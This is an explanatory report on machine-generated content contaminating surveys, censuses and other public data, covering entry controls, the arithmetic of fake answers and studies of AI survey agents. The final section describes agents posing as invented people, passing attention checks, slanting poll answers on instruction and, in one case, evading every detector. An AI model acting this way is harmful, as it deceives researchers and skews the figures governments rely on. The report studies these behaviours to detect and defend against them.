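# Protecting public data from contamination by machine-generated content

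## What counts as contamination of public data by machine-generated content?

Machine-generated content contaminates public data when it enters a dataset whose users assume it comes from real people or describes real events. Such content includes text, answers, images or whole records produced mainly by software, including AI models. Governments use surveys, censuses, registers and public consultations to set budgets, plan services and write rules, and they rely on each record to reflect a real person or event. Generative AI has made it easy to produce realistic records that don't.

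The datasets at risk are part of public data infrastructure. In *Data Infrastructure*, Dodds and Wells (2019) compare data to roads. Just as a road network includes signs, rules and maintenance bodies as well as tarmac, data infrastructure includes standards, policies, governing organisations and contributors as well as datasets. For public bodies, it covers the datasets, registers, repositories and consultation systems they run or rely on, and the rules for adding to them.

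Those rules differ a good deal. The American Community Survey, which asks US households about matters such as work and housing, reaches over 3.5 million addresses a year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Other Ways to Respond*. The Bureau picks the addresses from its official inventory of living quarters, according to its page *Why was my address selected for the American Community Survey (ACS)?* A register is an authoritative list, such as the list of schools, with their addresses and head teachers, that the UK's Government Digital Service published. The service put a single government employee, the custodian, in charge of each register. Anyone may contribute to a consultation. When a US federal agency wants to change a regulation, such as one on the water use of dishwashers, it publishes the draft and invites comments from the public.

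People who use such data almost never meet the person behind an entry, so they depend on its provenance, the record of where the data came from, who made it and what anyone has done to it since. A completed census form has an address and a date of receipt attached, while a comment typed into a web form may have only a name that nobody checked.

### Synthetic data and AI tools

Whether a machine-made record contaminates a dataset depends on what users believe about it. An agency that wants outsiders to study tax returns without exposing any taxpayer can generate artificial returns with similar statistical patterns. These returns are not contamination if the agency labels them as synthetic data. Nor are questionnaire answers that researchers generate with an AI model in place of people (simulated respondents), if the researchers disclose what they did. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey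 Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) ask researchers at a minimum to keep such answers clearly distinct from human ones. If somebody later drops the label and merges the file with real interviews, the merged file is contaminated, even though no answer has changed.

Agencies and pollsters also use AI to process answers from real people. It transcribes and translates interviews, cleans files and sorts free-text answers into categories. The task force rates AI analysis as high-risk because results vary between prompts and model versions and the errors are hard to trace. But these are errors in processing real answers, and staff who doubt a result can check it against the original.

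Missing answers are a harder case. Statisticians have long filled gaps with estimates from explicit models, and some researchers now use a language model instead. The task force warns that a prompted model may extrapolate beyond the human data in ways that nobody can inspect. Flagging the filled cells keeps their origin clear, but without flags, users will read the model's guesses as people's answers.

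### Three ways for AI to answer a survey

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, published a test of an AI agent that answered survey questions much as a person would and passed the usual quality checks. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that his paper, and much of the writing on the subject, conflated three separate things. They released the reply themselves after the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still useful, regardless of how common AI answers are.

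Respondents may use AI to help them answer, usually on open questions, which ask for a few sentences in their own words. Someone who thinks in Polish and has a chatbot put the answer into English has still given their own answer, but someone who pastes in the question and submits whatever comes back has not. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe these uses as a continuum of increasing automation with no clear cutoff. Under the definition above, an answer is contaminated if software mainly produced it, so the same form may also contain genuine answers, such as the respondent's age, income and postcode.

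A person may instead give their survey link to an AI agent, which reads the questions, clicks through the pages and submits the form. All the answers are then machine-generated, although the invitation went to a real person. If the survey issues one link per invited person, each of them can contaminate at most one record.

Getting an agent to operate unaided inside a survey panel is much harder. A panel is a standing pool of people who take surveys repeatedly and whom its operator tracks. The agent needs an account, a credible history, an identity that stays consistent from one survey to the next, and a device that passes the operator's checks. The reply argues that Westwood's experiment never tested this. Leib Litman, whose company CloudResearch supplies survey participants and sells fraud detection, makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat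 to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He compares having your own agent take your own survey to taking money from a piggy bank, and getting one into a survey on a commercial platform to robbing a bank vault. Both men with companies to protect have an interest in panels being secure. If agents do get in, though, the damage has no natural limit, since one person could run any number of accounts.

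Rilla and colleagues instead put both kinds of agent under one heading and add a category that the reply lacks, for people who change their behaviour because they suspect that AI is present. For instance, participants in an online experiment might trust a human partner less. This distorts a study without adding any machine-made records to it, so it is not contamination in the sense used here.

### Machine-made and false are different things

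A machine-made record is contamination if users of the data take its answers for a person's own, even if the answers are accurate. An agent that knows its owner's date of birth and employer may fill in a form correctly, perhaps more accurately than the owner would. The contamination matters most in surveys that collect information only the person can supply, such as an opinion or how their back feels this week.

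People gave false answers to surveys long before AI. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) recount in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* that when researchers in the 1970s asked about a drug that did not exist, 4% of respondents said they had used it. In a large US study of adolescents, 253 said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who later met them in person could confirm only two. Johnson and Williams note in *AI Threats to Official Statistics* that some interviewers also invented responses before the AI revolution, and they worry that AI now makes this easy.

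In survey research, a bogus respondent is a person or program that completes a survey without trying to answer truthfully, usually for the reward. Litman's team traced many of the suspicious accounts on one American platform to India, partly by showing respondents pictures of things with different names in Indian and American English. About 96% of the problem respondents gave the Indian name, such as brinjal for eggplant. The team also found people buying and selling account numbers on Facebook. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) asked Americans what they would like elected leaders in Washington to get done. The answers included passages from biographies of George Washington, which respondents had apparently found by typing the question into a search engine.

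Kennedy and colleagues concluded that whether an interview is credible matters more than whether a bot or a careless person produced it. That is right about the size of the error in a published figure, and the arithmetic below is the same for both. Their conclusion is less helpful for prevention, because a check that stops a careless person may not stop a bot.

### Random samples and volunteers

How easily either kind of fake gets in depends largely on how a survey finds its respondents. In a probability sample, the researcher starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population (the sampling frame), picks names or addresses from it at random and contacts only those. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, explains in its May 2026 *Q&A* on AI and polling that it selects home addresses at random, writes to them by post and accepts no volunteers. An opt-in sample consists of people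 who signed up themselves, often after seeing an advertisement that promised a reward. In Pew's hypothetical example, a fraudster running five bot accounts that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day would earn $30,000 a month, whereas someone using AI to answer Pew's own surveys would earn about $22. In Kennedy and colleagues' comparison, which used data from 2019, bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the samples from opt-in and crowdsourcing sources and 1% of those recruited through random addresses. Random selection lets the researcher decide who can take part, but it does not make a survey good by itself. Pew points to recent election polls that used it and went badly wrong because of poor weighting, the step that adjusts a sample to match the population.

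### How fake answers change a figure

Suppose that a survey asks a yes/no question. Let *c* be the share of fake records in the data, *h* the true rate of "yes" among the real people, and *b* the rate of "yes" among the fakes. The figure that the survey reports is then

estimate = (1 − *c*)·*h* + *c*·*b*

This is a simple case of a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. The model treats the data as a mixture of two populations, one that the researcher wants to know about and one that got in by accident. *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (Kim, 2026) applies the model to careless survey answers.

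In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 records, 100 are fake, so *c* is 10%, and 60% of the fakes answer yes to each question. If the question is about something 4% of real people have done, the 900 real records contain 36 yeses and the fakes add 60. The result is 96 out of 1,000, or 9.6%, more than double the true rate. If the question is about something half the population does, the real records contain 450 yeses, the fakes again add 60, and the result is 51%. The same fakes shift the first figure by 5.6 percentage points but the second by only 1.

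The error, the estimate minus the true rate, is *c*·(*b* − *h*). It grows with the share of fakes and with the gap between the rate among fakes and the rate among people.

| True rate among people | Reported rate (*c* = 10%, *b* = 60%) | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | +6.0 |
| 4% | 9.6% | +5.6 |
| 50% | 51.0% | +1.0 |
| 60% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.0% | −3.0 |

Estimates of rare behaviours are distorted most because bogus respondents tend to answer yes. Kennedy and colleagues found that 78% of them approved of President Trump and 84% approved of the health care law associated with his predecessor. Estimates of very common behaviours come out too low, but by less, and an error of a few points on 90% rarely changes a conclusion. But a behaviour that nobody engages in appears to be practised by 6% of people.

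This happened when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2020, from an opt-in sample, that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to ward off COVID-19, with the same figure for soapy water and for household cleaner. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with added checks, such as asking whether the respondent had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. In their first sample of 600 people, 23.3% failed at least one check. Of those, 37.9% reported swallowing or gargling some cleaning product, against 1.3% of the rest. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall rate of about 9.8%, over seven times the rate among respondents who passed. In a second sample, the team also asked people to confirm and describe what they had done. Only one case remained after this questioning, from a respondent who claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and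 weigh 1,900 pounds.

Fake respondents are also concentrated in particular groups, so *c* can be modest for a whole sample and large for part of it. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 20% of US adults under 30 in a December 2023 poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to a random sample. If fake answers explain the whole gap, more than one in six of the supposed young adults were fake, even assuming that every fake agreed with the statement. That share is plausible, because in an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Bogus respondents may pick these identities to get past screening questions.

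The true rate for the submarine question is practically zero, so the formula reduces to *c*·*b* and the reported figure is a lower bound on the share of fake respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, used four such questions in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 Americans. One in ten said they had been to the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

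This shortcut does not work for ordinary questions, because a survey gives one number and the formula has three unknowns. A reported 9.6% could mean a true rate of 4% with the fakes described above, or a true rate of 9.6% with no fakes. Kim points out that the data alone cannot normally determine the true value. Researchers can still set limits on it. If they know that a tenth of the records are fake but not how the fakes answered, a reported 9.6% fits any true rate from zero to 10.7%, and a reported 51% fits any true rate from about 46% to 57%.

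Researchers sometimes add noise to data on purpose, in a way they can later correct for. *Directional Gaussian hypergeometric beta distributions and their uses in contaminated binary sampling* (2025) describes a survey on a sensitive subject, such as infidelity, in which respondents privately roll a die and have to answer truthfully only if it lands on one or two. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether that person has cheated, so respondents have less reason to lie. Because the researchers know the odds of a truthful answer, they can estimate the rate of infidelity in the population. When someone slips fake responses into a survey, researchers aren't given those odds, so they can't correct for the fakes in the same way.

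The margin of error, the "plus or minus" published with a poll, does not reveal this bias either. It measures only sampling error, the chance variation that comes from reaching some people rather than others. For a random sample of 1,000 and a result of 9.6%, the usual calculation gives a margin of about 1.8 points, so the range is 7.8% to 11.4%, which excludes the true 4%. With 10,000 records and the same share of fakes, the margin narrows to about 0.6 points around the same wrong figure. For a result of 51% from 1,000 records, the margin of roughly 3 points easily covers the true 50%. But as Kennedy and colleagues point out, even a small bias can matter when many polls share it, for instance on a policy with support near half. Averaging those polls cancels much of the sampling error but does not remove the bias.

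## How do statistical agencies control what enters their data?

Statistical agencies try to control who can add a record to a dataset, because nobody can subtract fake answers without knowing how many there are and what they contain. An entry control is any rule or check that limits who can add a record. Agencies that produce official statistics, which a public body publishes under a legal mandate and to published quality standards, use a long series of these controls. Canada and Australia each held a census in 2026, mostly online, and their procedures show what each control can catch.

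### From the law to the address list

Statistics Canada conducts its census under the Statistics Act, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) does so under the Census and Statistics Act 1905, which requires a census every five years. Taking part is compulsory in both countries, and Australians who don't complete the form can face fines of up to A$364 a day, according to Information Age (2026), a technology news site. Compulsion mainly helps keep the responses representative, since a voluntary census would miss more of the people who move often, distrust the government or have little time. Both laws also make it an offence to give a deliberately false answer, though this deters only people the agency can identify.

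The law restricts staff as well. According to Statistics Canada's *Frequently asked questions*, census employees undergo credit and criminal record checks and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy. Secrecy encourages honest answers, because a tenant who has sublet a room can report the lodger without worrying that the landlord will find out. The background checks matter for the data too, because staff who fill in forms on doorsteps could easily invent answers.

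For a census, a statistical agency typically assembles a list of dwellings from postal files, earlier censuses and local building records, and sends staff out to check parts of it on foot. The agency uses the list to see which homes have not answered and to spot forms from addresses that do not exist. Errors in the list carry over into the count. A basement flat missing from the list gets no letter, while a demolished house still on it looks like a household that refuses to answer.

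A household survey contacts only a random selection of the addresses on its list, so people can't volunteer to take part. The American Community Survey selects about one in 40 homes each year. In Canada's census, about a quarter of households, chosen at random, get a long form with extra questions, and the rest get a short one.

### One code for each dwelling

Each invitation letter for Canada's 2026 census carried a 16-digit code, unique to the dwelling, that the household needed to open the online form. Statistics Canada's *Completing the online questionnaire* explains that a code may fail because the agency has already received a completed form from that household. So the code keeps out people without a letter and stops a household from answering twice.

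Guessing a code is impractical. Canada had about 16 million private dwellings at its 2021 census, and there are 10<sup>16</sup> possible 16-digit numbers. If valid codes are scattered at random, about one number in 625 million is valid. A program making a thousand guesses a second would find a valid code about once a week, after hundreds of millions of failed attempts that could alert the agency's staff.

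But the code doesn't show who used it. It could be a flatmate, a thief or an AI agent that a resident had given the code to. Canadians without a letter could also get a code on the census website, and Australians in the same situation could get a Census number online, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Millions of Australians helping shape the future through the 2026 Census* (2026). Agencies need such a service because letters get lost and address lists have gaps, but it weakens the link between a code and an address.

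If a fraudster obtains a family's code and submits a false form first, the website rejects the code when the family tries to answer. Statistics Canada's instructions direct them to a telephone help line, where staff can look into the problem. If the family never meant to answer, nobody calls and the false form may go unnoticed.

Fraudsters can also impersonate the agency. Information Age reported that scammers were using AI to make realistic documents that led people to fake census websites designed to collect personal information. Such a site could also collect census codes. Canada therefore tells respondents to check that the web address ends in ".gc.ca", and its census staff carry photo identification that households can verify by phone.

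### Checking the answers

Online forms run simple checks while respondents can still correct their answers. In Canada, a page with blank or incomplete answers reloads with links to the questions that need attention. Forms can also flag an age of 190 or a mother two years older than her son. These checks catch typing errors and skipped questions, but not plausible lies.

Staff then follow up with households that have not finished. Statistics Canada keeps partial answers and may contact the household for the rest. If nobody is at home, its staff may ask neighbours how many people live there, but not their ages or incomes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics planned to hire more than 30,000 temporary workers. Its field staff had started following up with non-responders by 24 August, less than two weeks after census night, according to its *Census completions pass 10 million* (2026).

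Follow-up matters because people who answer easily differ from people who don't. If *r* is the share of households that respond, and the two groups have different rates of whatever the survey measures, the error from missing answers is

error = (1 − *r*) × (rate among respondents − rate among non-respondents)

Statistics Canada (2026) reported that 91.2% of households completed the 2026 census form without help from census staff, and that the overall response rate reached 98.4%. If 4% of people who respond are unemployed, against 6% of those who don't, an unemployment figure based only on respondents would be 0.18 percentage points too low at the first rate and 0.03 points too low at the second.

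A visit can also expose a fake, since staff can see whether the house exists and anyone lives there. But a dishonest interviewer may skip the visit and invent the answers. To catch this, survey managers contact a sample of households again and ask whether the interview took place.

After collection, staff look for contradictions and fill gaps, a stage known as editing and imputation. A common rule, from a 1976 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Tim Holt, is to change as few answers as possible to make the record pass every check. For example, a form may list a seven-year-old who is married and is the spouse of the householder. One check forbids married seven-year-olds, and another requires a spouse to be married. Changing only the marital status would fail the second check, but changing only the age satisfies both, so staff replace the age.

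The software can replace a spouse's age with the one from a similar household whose form passed all the checks. The agency marks the value as imputed, and because the procedure follows stated rules, another statistician can rerun it and get the same kind of result. Imputation makes a dataset complete and consistent, but it can't make it true, because a carefully invented form has no contradictions for the checks to find.

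The ABS uses machine-learning models to assign standard codes to people's written descriptions of their occupation, religion or ancestry. It trains and runs the models on its own systems.

### Checking the count against other evidence

Agencies can compare survey records with administrative data, which governments collect for purposes such as taxation and benefits. If a census finds far fewer infants in a city than the birth register suggests, one of the two is wrong. Matching individual records works better, because an invented person often appears in no other file.

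Matching records can also introduce errors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026), a disputed report, describes how the Bureau's system matches records. It verifies a Social Security number if the record has one. Otherwise, it compares name, date of birth, sex and address with a reference file, scores the possible matches and accepts one only if its score is above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the system can merge two people who share a name and birthday. If it is too high, the system can miss someone who has married, changed her surname and moved. A missing match is therefore a reason to check a record more closely, not proof that it is fake.

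The next check is a second, smaller survey. Australia's, described in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Post Census Review* (2026), is compulsory. Selected households answer by phone, usually in under ten minutes. The interviewer asks where each person was on census night, whether they were on a census form and at which address, and whether a form from another address could also have included them. The bureau then matches these answers against census records to estimate how many people the census missed or counted twice.

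The arithmetic resembles the method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose that the census recorded 950 people in a district. The second survey interviews 200 people there and finds 190 of them in the census, so the census caught 95% of residents. The estimated population is

950 ÷ 0.95 = 1,000

This assumes that being in the census doesn't make someone more likely to be in the second survey. In practice, people who avoid one often avoid the other, so the estimate tends to be low.

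Fake records make the estimate too high. If somebody had added 50 invented people to the district's forms, the census would show 1,000 records, and the same calculation would give 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053. The second survey can't correct for this by itself, because it starts from real people and looks for their forms. To find the invented ones, the agency has to draw a sample of census records and check that each person exists.

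Agencies' data is reviewed again before and after publication. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australians come together to complete the 2026 Census* (2026), the census data will go through a formal clearance process that includes independent experts, and the first results will appear in June 2027. Statistics Canada plans to publish its population and dwelling counts on 10 February 2027, in the first of seven releases. Agencies publish their methods and response rates with the figures so that outsiders can look for mistakes, and they issue revisions when someone finds one. Fixed release dates also limit political interference, because people would notice if a minister held back an unwelcome number.

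### Australia's census of August 2026

These checks are sufficient only if nobody can reach the data except through the form. On census night in 2016, attackers flooded the ABS's online form with traffic, and the ABS took it down for 40 hours. The agency reported repelling almost a billion attempted attacks during the 2021 census.

In May 2026, less than three months before the next census, the Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Readiness for the 2026 Census* (2026) concluded that the ABS still had to fix important weaknesses in its wider network. The ABS had not properly included that network in its planning, although auditors had raised a similar problem before the 2021 census. Testing of the online form had gone well. In a three-day simulation in August 2025, staff and contractors detected and stopped a series of attacks with no effect on users.

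The ABS had been working since 2023 on basic security measures that the government expects of its agencies, and had repeatedly missed its deadlines. In March 2026, some outside security assessments that should have been finished had not started, and the firms bidding for them said the work could take up to three months. The auditors also noticed that in January the ABS had lowered its forecast of the remaining risk from "medium-high" to "medium" for no evident reason. A month earlier, it had raised the level of risk it would accept from "low" to "medium".

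A weak internal network could lead to more data contamination than a stolen access code. A thief with a code can submit one false form, but an intruder in the processing systems could in principle alter or add records in bulk, after all the entry checks. The auditors did not report that this had happened. They did not test the controls themselves, and data quality was outside the scope of their audit.

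The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) accepted all four recommendations from an audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). They covered risk management, earlier expert advice, security documents and the wider network. In *ABS response to ANAO Audit* (2026), the bureau said it had already carried out two and would complete the others before census night on 11 August.

The ABS said collection then went smoothly for most people. It had over eight million household forms by midnight on census night and close to 10.5 million by mid-October. It expected a response rate above 95%, compared with 96.1% in 2021, and more than 85% of forms to be submitted online. Canada's response rate of 98.4% was slightly above its 2021 rate, and its online share rose from 84.1% to 88.6%. These rates are evidence that the two agencies reached nearly everyone, but not that the answers were true, since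 a false form raises the response rate as much as an honest one.

### The standards behind the steps

International standards lead statistical agencies in different countries to work in similar ways. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. One principle requires agencies to keep individual records confidential and use them only for statistics. Another allows them to draw on any type of source, including administrative records, as long as they consider its quality, timeliness and cost and the burden on respondents. Agencies must also publish information about their sources and methods, and they may comment publicly when somebody misuses their figures. No court enforces the principles, though they carry moral weight.

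The European Statistics Code of Practice has 16 principles, which cover the agency (its independence, legal powers, money and staff), its procedures and its published figures. For example, agencies must routinely monitor data collection, data entry and coding, and regularly review their editing and imputation methods. Statisticians from other countries periodically visit each agency to assess how well it follows the code.

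In 2020 the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of US government statisticians, published *A Framework for Data Quality*, which divides quality into 11 dimensions under three headings. Utility includes relevance and timeliness, objectivity covers accuracy and coherence, and integrity covers scientific integrity, credibility, security and confidentiality. Separate headings are useful because a dataset can do well under one and badly under another. The Australian auditors, for instance, found security problems but no errors in the data. The framework also applies to administrative and commercial data, which aren't collected by drawing a random sample from an address list.

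US statistical agencies must also follow a regulation known as the Trust Regulation. It requires them to produce relevant and timely information, be credible and accurate, be objective, and protect confidentiality. It also requires the departments above them to support this work (Johnson, 2026, *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*, Brookings Institution).

Information about the origin of a figure needs a format that other people's software can read. The Data Documentation Initiative's format for surveys records the wording of each question, who was eligible and how the agency chose its sample. Central banks and statistical offices exchange tables in a format called SDMX, in which a short code beside a number can mark it as estimated, imputed or provisional. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, records which file someone started with, what they did to it and who they were.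 Anyone who copies the data can delete these labels, and showing that nobody has altered them takes a further tool, such as a digital signature.

### Response, money, staff and independence

Following up on non-responders and checking records is expensive. Australia's budget for the 2026 census was A$726 million, up from A$577 million for the previous one, or about A$69 for each household form received. Few surveys have a budget that large or the publicity of a census.

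Johnson reports that most US household surveys had response rates of 70% to 80% in the 2000s. The response rate for the Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, fell to a record low of 64% in November 2025, the month a long government shutdown ended. In the UK, response to the equivalent survey fell below 20%, and the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual figures from October 2023 to January 2024. In their place it published experimental estimates that drew on administrative data. With the hypothetical unemployment rates above (4% among respondents and 6% among the rest), a 64% response rate would make the estimate 0.7 points too low, and a 20% rate would make it 1.6 points too low. Weighting can remove only the part of that error that comes from characteristics the agency knows about.

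A low response rate makes each fake answer count for more, since 50 fakes are 5% of 1,000 records but 20% of 250. It doesn't let fake answers in by itself.

*The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Statistical Association, covers the 13 main US statistical agencies. All lost staff in 2025, and most lost 20% to 30%. Eight had lost at least 16% of their purchasing power since 2009. The staff figures are estimates, drawn partly from news reports and former employees, because several agencies had not published any.

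| Agency | Change in staff, 2024 to 2025 | Change in real budget, 2009 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | −15% | −3.0% (current surveys only) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | −20% | −18.7% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | −10% | −16.3% |
| Economic Research Service | −26% | −28.3% |
| Energy Information Administration | −35% | −16.1% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | −95% | −7.5% |

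The education agency kept three employees. It depends on contractors to collect its data, and after the government cancelled nearly all of its contracts and restored some, Bowen and colleagues doubted that enough people remained to supervise the work. Software can run some controls with few staff, such as issuing access codes and rejecting duplicates, but people have to visit households that don't respond, investigate odd records and update the address list. Agencies also lost outside reviewers when the administration closed ten expert advisory committees, saying the committees had served their purpose. Other measures allowed more hiring, including a partial easing of the hiring freeze at the Bureau of Labor Statistics and permission for the Census Bureau to recruit field staff.

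Statistical agencies need independence because the people who run the checks could also tamper with the results, which access codes can't prevent. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over accusations that Bowen and colleagues call unfounded. The administration also replaced the career officials serving as chief statistician and as acting head of the Census Bureau with political appointees. In July 2025, before the firing, the American Statistical Association's team reported that it had found no interference with the underlying data or published estimates. Even so, the share of US adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September, according to a survey that Bowen and colleagues commissioned. People who distrust an agency have less reason to answer its questions.

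A dispute in August 2026, unrelated to AI, also concerned independence. A Census Bureau report on noncitizen voting stated that over 24,000 voters in the 2020 election were noncitizens according to federal records, counting only high-confidence matches. Critics in NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) suspected matching errors and noted that the report had no named author. The American Statistical Association (2026) asked the Bureau to withdraw the report as contrary to its mission and standards. A day after the report's release, officials removed a ban on political interference from departmental policy, according to The Census Project's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The Trust Regulation separately requires statistical agencies to produce data free from undue influence or the appearance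 of it.

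## How easily can AI answer an online survey, and how often does it?

Opinion polls and academic studies seldom have the access codes, field staff and follow-up visits that protect a census. Many pay volunteers to answer online and rely on attention checks, which test whether respondents are reading, for example by telling them to choose "disagree" on a particular line. A survey agent, an AI program that completes a whole survey for a person, can now pass almost all of these checks. In most measurements on the better-run platforms, however, a few per cent of respondents or fewer use one.

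### What Westwood's agent could do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gave an AI survey agent 20 attention checks from published research. He ran each check 300 times, each time assigning the agent a new invented person with an age, income, education, home state and party. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, and all ten were on two of the checks.

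Pollsters also use trap questions, such as whether the respondent has been to the International Space Station. The agent passed all of these, and never claimed to have visited the moon or been president. Some researchers instead set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing computer code or reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of these. It did worse at hiding its general knowledge. It got about 75% of US state capitals right, which Westwood thought was too good for a typical respondent.

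The agent could also slant its answers on request. When Westwood told it to favour the Republican Party, it chose the Republican candidate for 2028 in 97.3% of runs, up from 38.3%. The mix of parties it claimed to belong to barely changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would have seen nothing odd.

Even without such an instruction, the agent distorted experiments. One well-known study tests whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a country that isn't a democracy. In a later replication with human participants, support was about 9 percentage points higher when the country wasn't a democracy. In the agent's answers, the gap was about 34 points, and the agent correctly guessed the purpose of the study in more than 84% of runs. An agent like this one exaggerates the effect that the researcher hopes to find, whereas careless people usually obscure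 a real effect.

Very few fake answers can change who leads a close poll. Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake answers for the trailing candidate would have reversed the lead. The number ranged from 10 to 52. In a hypothetical poll of 1,600 people with 784 for one candidate and 768 for the other (49% to 48%), 17 extra answers would put the second candidate ahead. An attacker would still need accounts on the panel, and the panel would have to invite those accounts to that poll. Westwood thinks samples drawn from random addresses are probably immune.

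The 99.8% figure is based on the agent's answers and gives little evidence of whether a platform would have noticed the agent. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without sending the agent through a live survey page, so those trials didn't test its typing, mouse movements or account. He did document complete runs on Qualtrics, a widely used survey website. He says he does not believe agents dominate survey panels.

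### Agents built into web browsers

Westwood had to write his own program, but since October 2025, when Perplexity released its Comet browser to the public, people have been able to ask a browser agent to fill in a form for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested three of these agents in February 2026: Perplexity's, and the versions of Claude and Gemini that work inside Google's Chrome browser. They used three versions of a short survey about drones and privacy, one of which asked respondents not to use AI and another of which blocked pasting. One instruction simply told the agent to fill out the survey, another added an opinion about new technology, and a third told the agent to avoid detection. Each agent attempted each version of the survey 30 times.

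| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asked people not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Blocked pasting | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini refused every time because the consent form showed that the survey needed answers from people. Agents finished fewer surveys when told to avoid detection (9 of 90) than when given the plain instruction (24 of 90). All versions of the survey asked which AI tools the respondent had used, and the agent disclosed that it was AI in 61 of the 63 completed surveys.

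A simple question therefore catches many off-the-shelf agents, at least when the user gives them short instructions. But whether it works depends on the product and on what the user types. When Westwood asked his agent to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was an AI model, it typed 17 every time, as did seven of the nine other models he tried.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for checks that still detect AI agents. They put 12 checks into one survey and had 211 people take it in person to measure how often real people fail them. Then they gave the same survey to the browser agents Atlas (from OpenAI) and Comet, the general-purpose agent Manus, and several agents that outside experts had built to escape detection.

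Seven of the tests were useless, including the attention check and the trap question. Either the agents passed them as easily as people did, or more than 16% of the people failed. The five that worked looked for things AI does differently:

- typing that is unusually fast or regular, or pasting that doesn't look human;
- a task in several parts that is easy for AI and hard for people;
- two instructions in transparent text, which a program reads and a person can't see;
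- reCAPTCHA, a Google service that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot.

Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five checks. The commercial agents failed at least one every time they worked alone, and so did the six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. When a person helped the agent, detection was less reliable, and a third of the runs with Atlas escaped it.

A seventh agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, although the designer left out reCAPTCHA to avoid breaking a browser's terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. That would deter a fraudster who wants the reward, but not someone who wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 17 fake answers in the hypothetical poll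 would cost about $106, and the attacker would also need to get 17 accounts onto the panel.

### How often people use AI in surveys

Published estimates of AI use in online surveys range from about 1% to more than 80%. The most quoted of the high figures comes from a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. They found that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with one open question. Some answers were plainly machine-made, including one with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But the 45% includes anyone who copied a word to look it up.

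For the main study, the group blocked pasting and added bot checks, as Rilla and colleagues had described in the earlier version of the paper. This time 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Another 1.6% (16 people) used "hazelnut", a word requested only in hidden white text. Nearly all of those 16 had good reCAPTCHA scores, so neither the hidden text nor reCAPTCHA could have replaced the other.

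Xu and Malkin set a stricter rule in their summer 2025 survey of people. They suspected AI help if a respondent copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in a similar amount from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. The rule flagged 8% of the 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid online tasks. They found no browser agents in either group.

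The largest comparison of platforms looked for AI agents and bots, not for people using AI to help them answer. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. An earlier count, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, was under 1% of about 4,800 responses and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The suspicious responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real AI agents the team ran through the survey outscored people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged respondents were scripted bots rather than AI agents.

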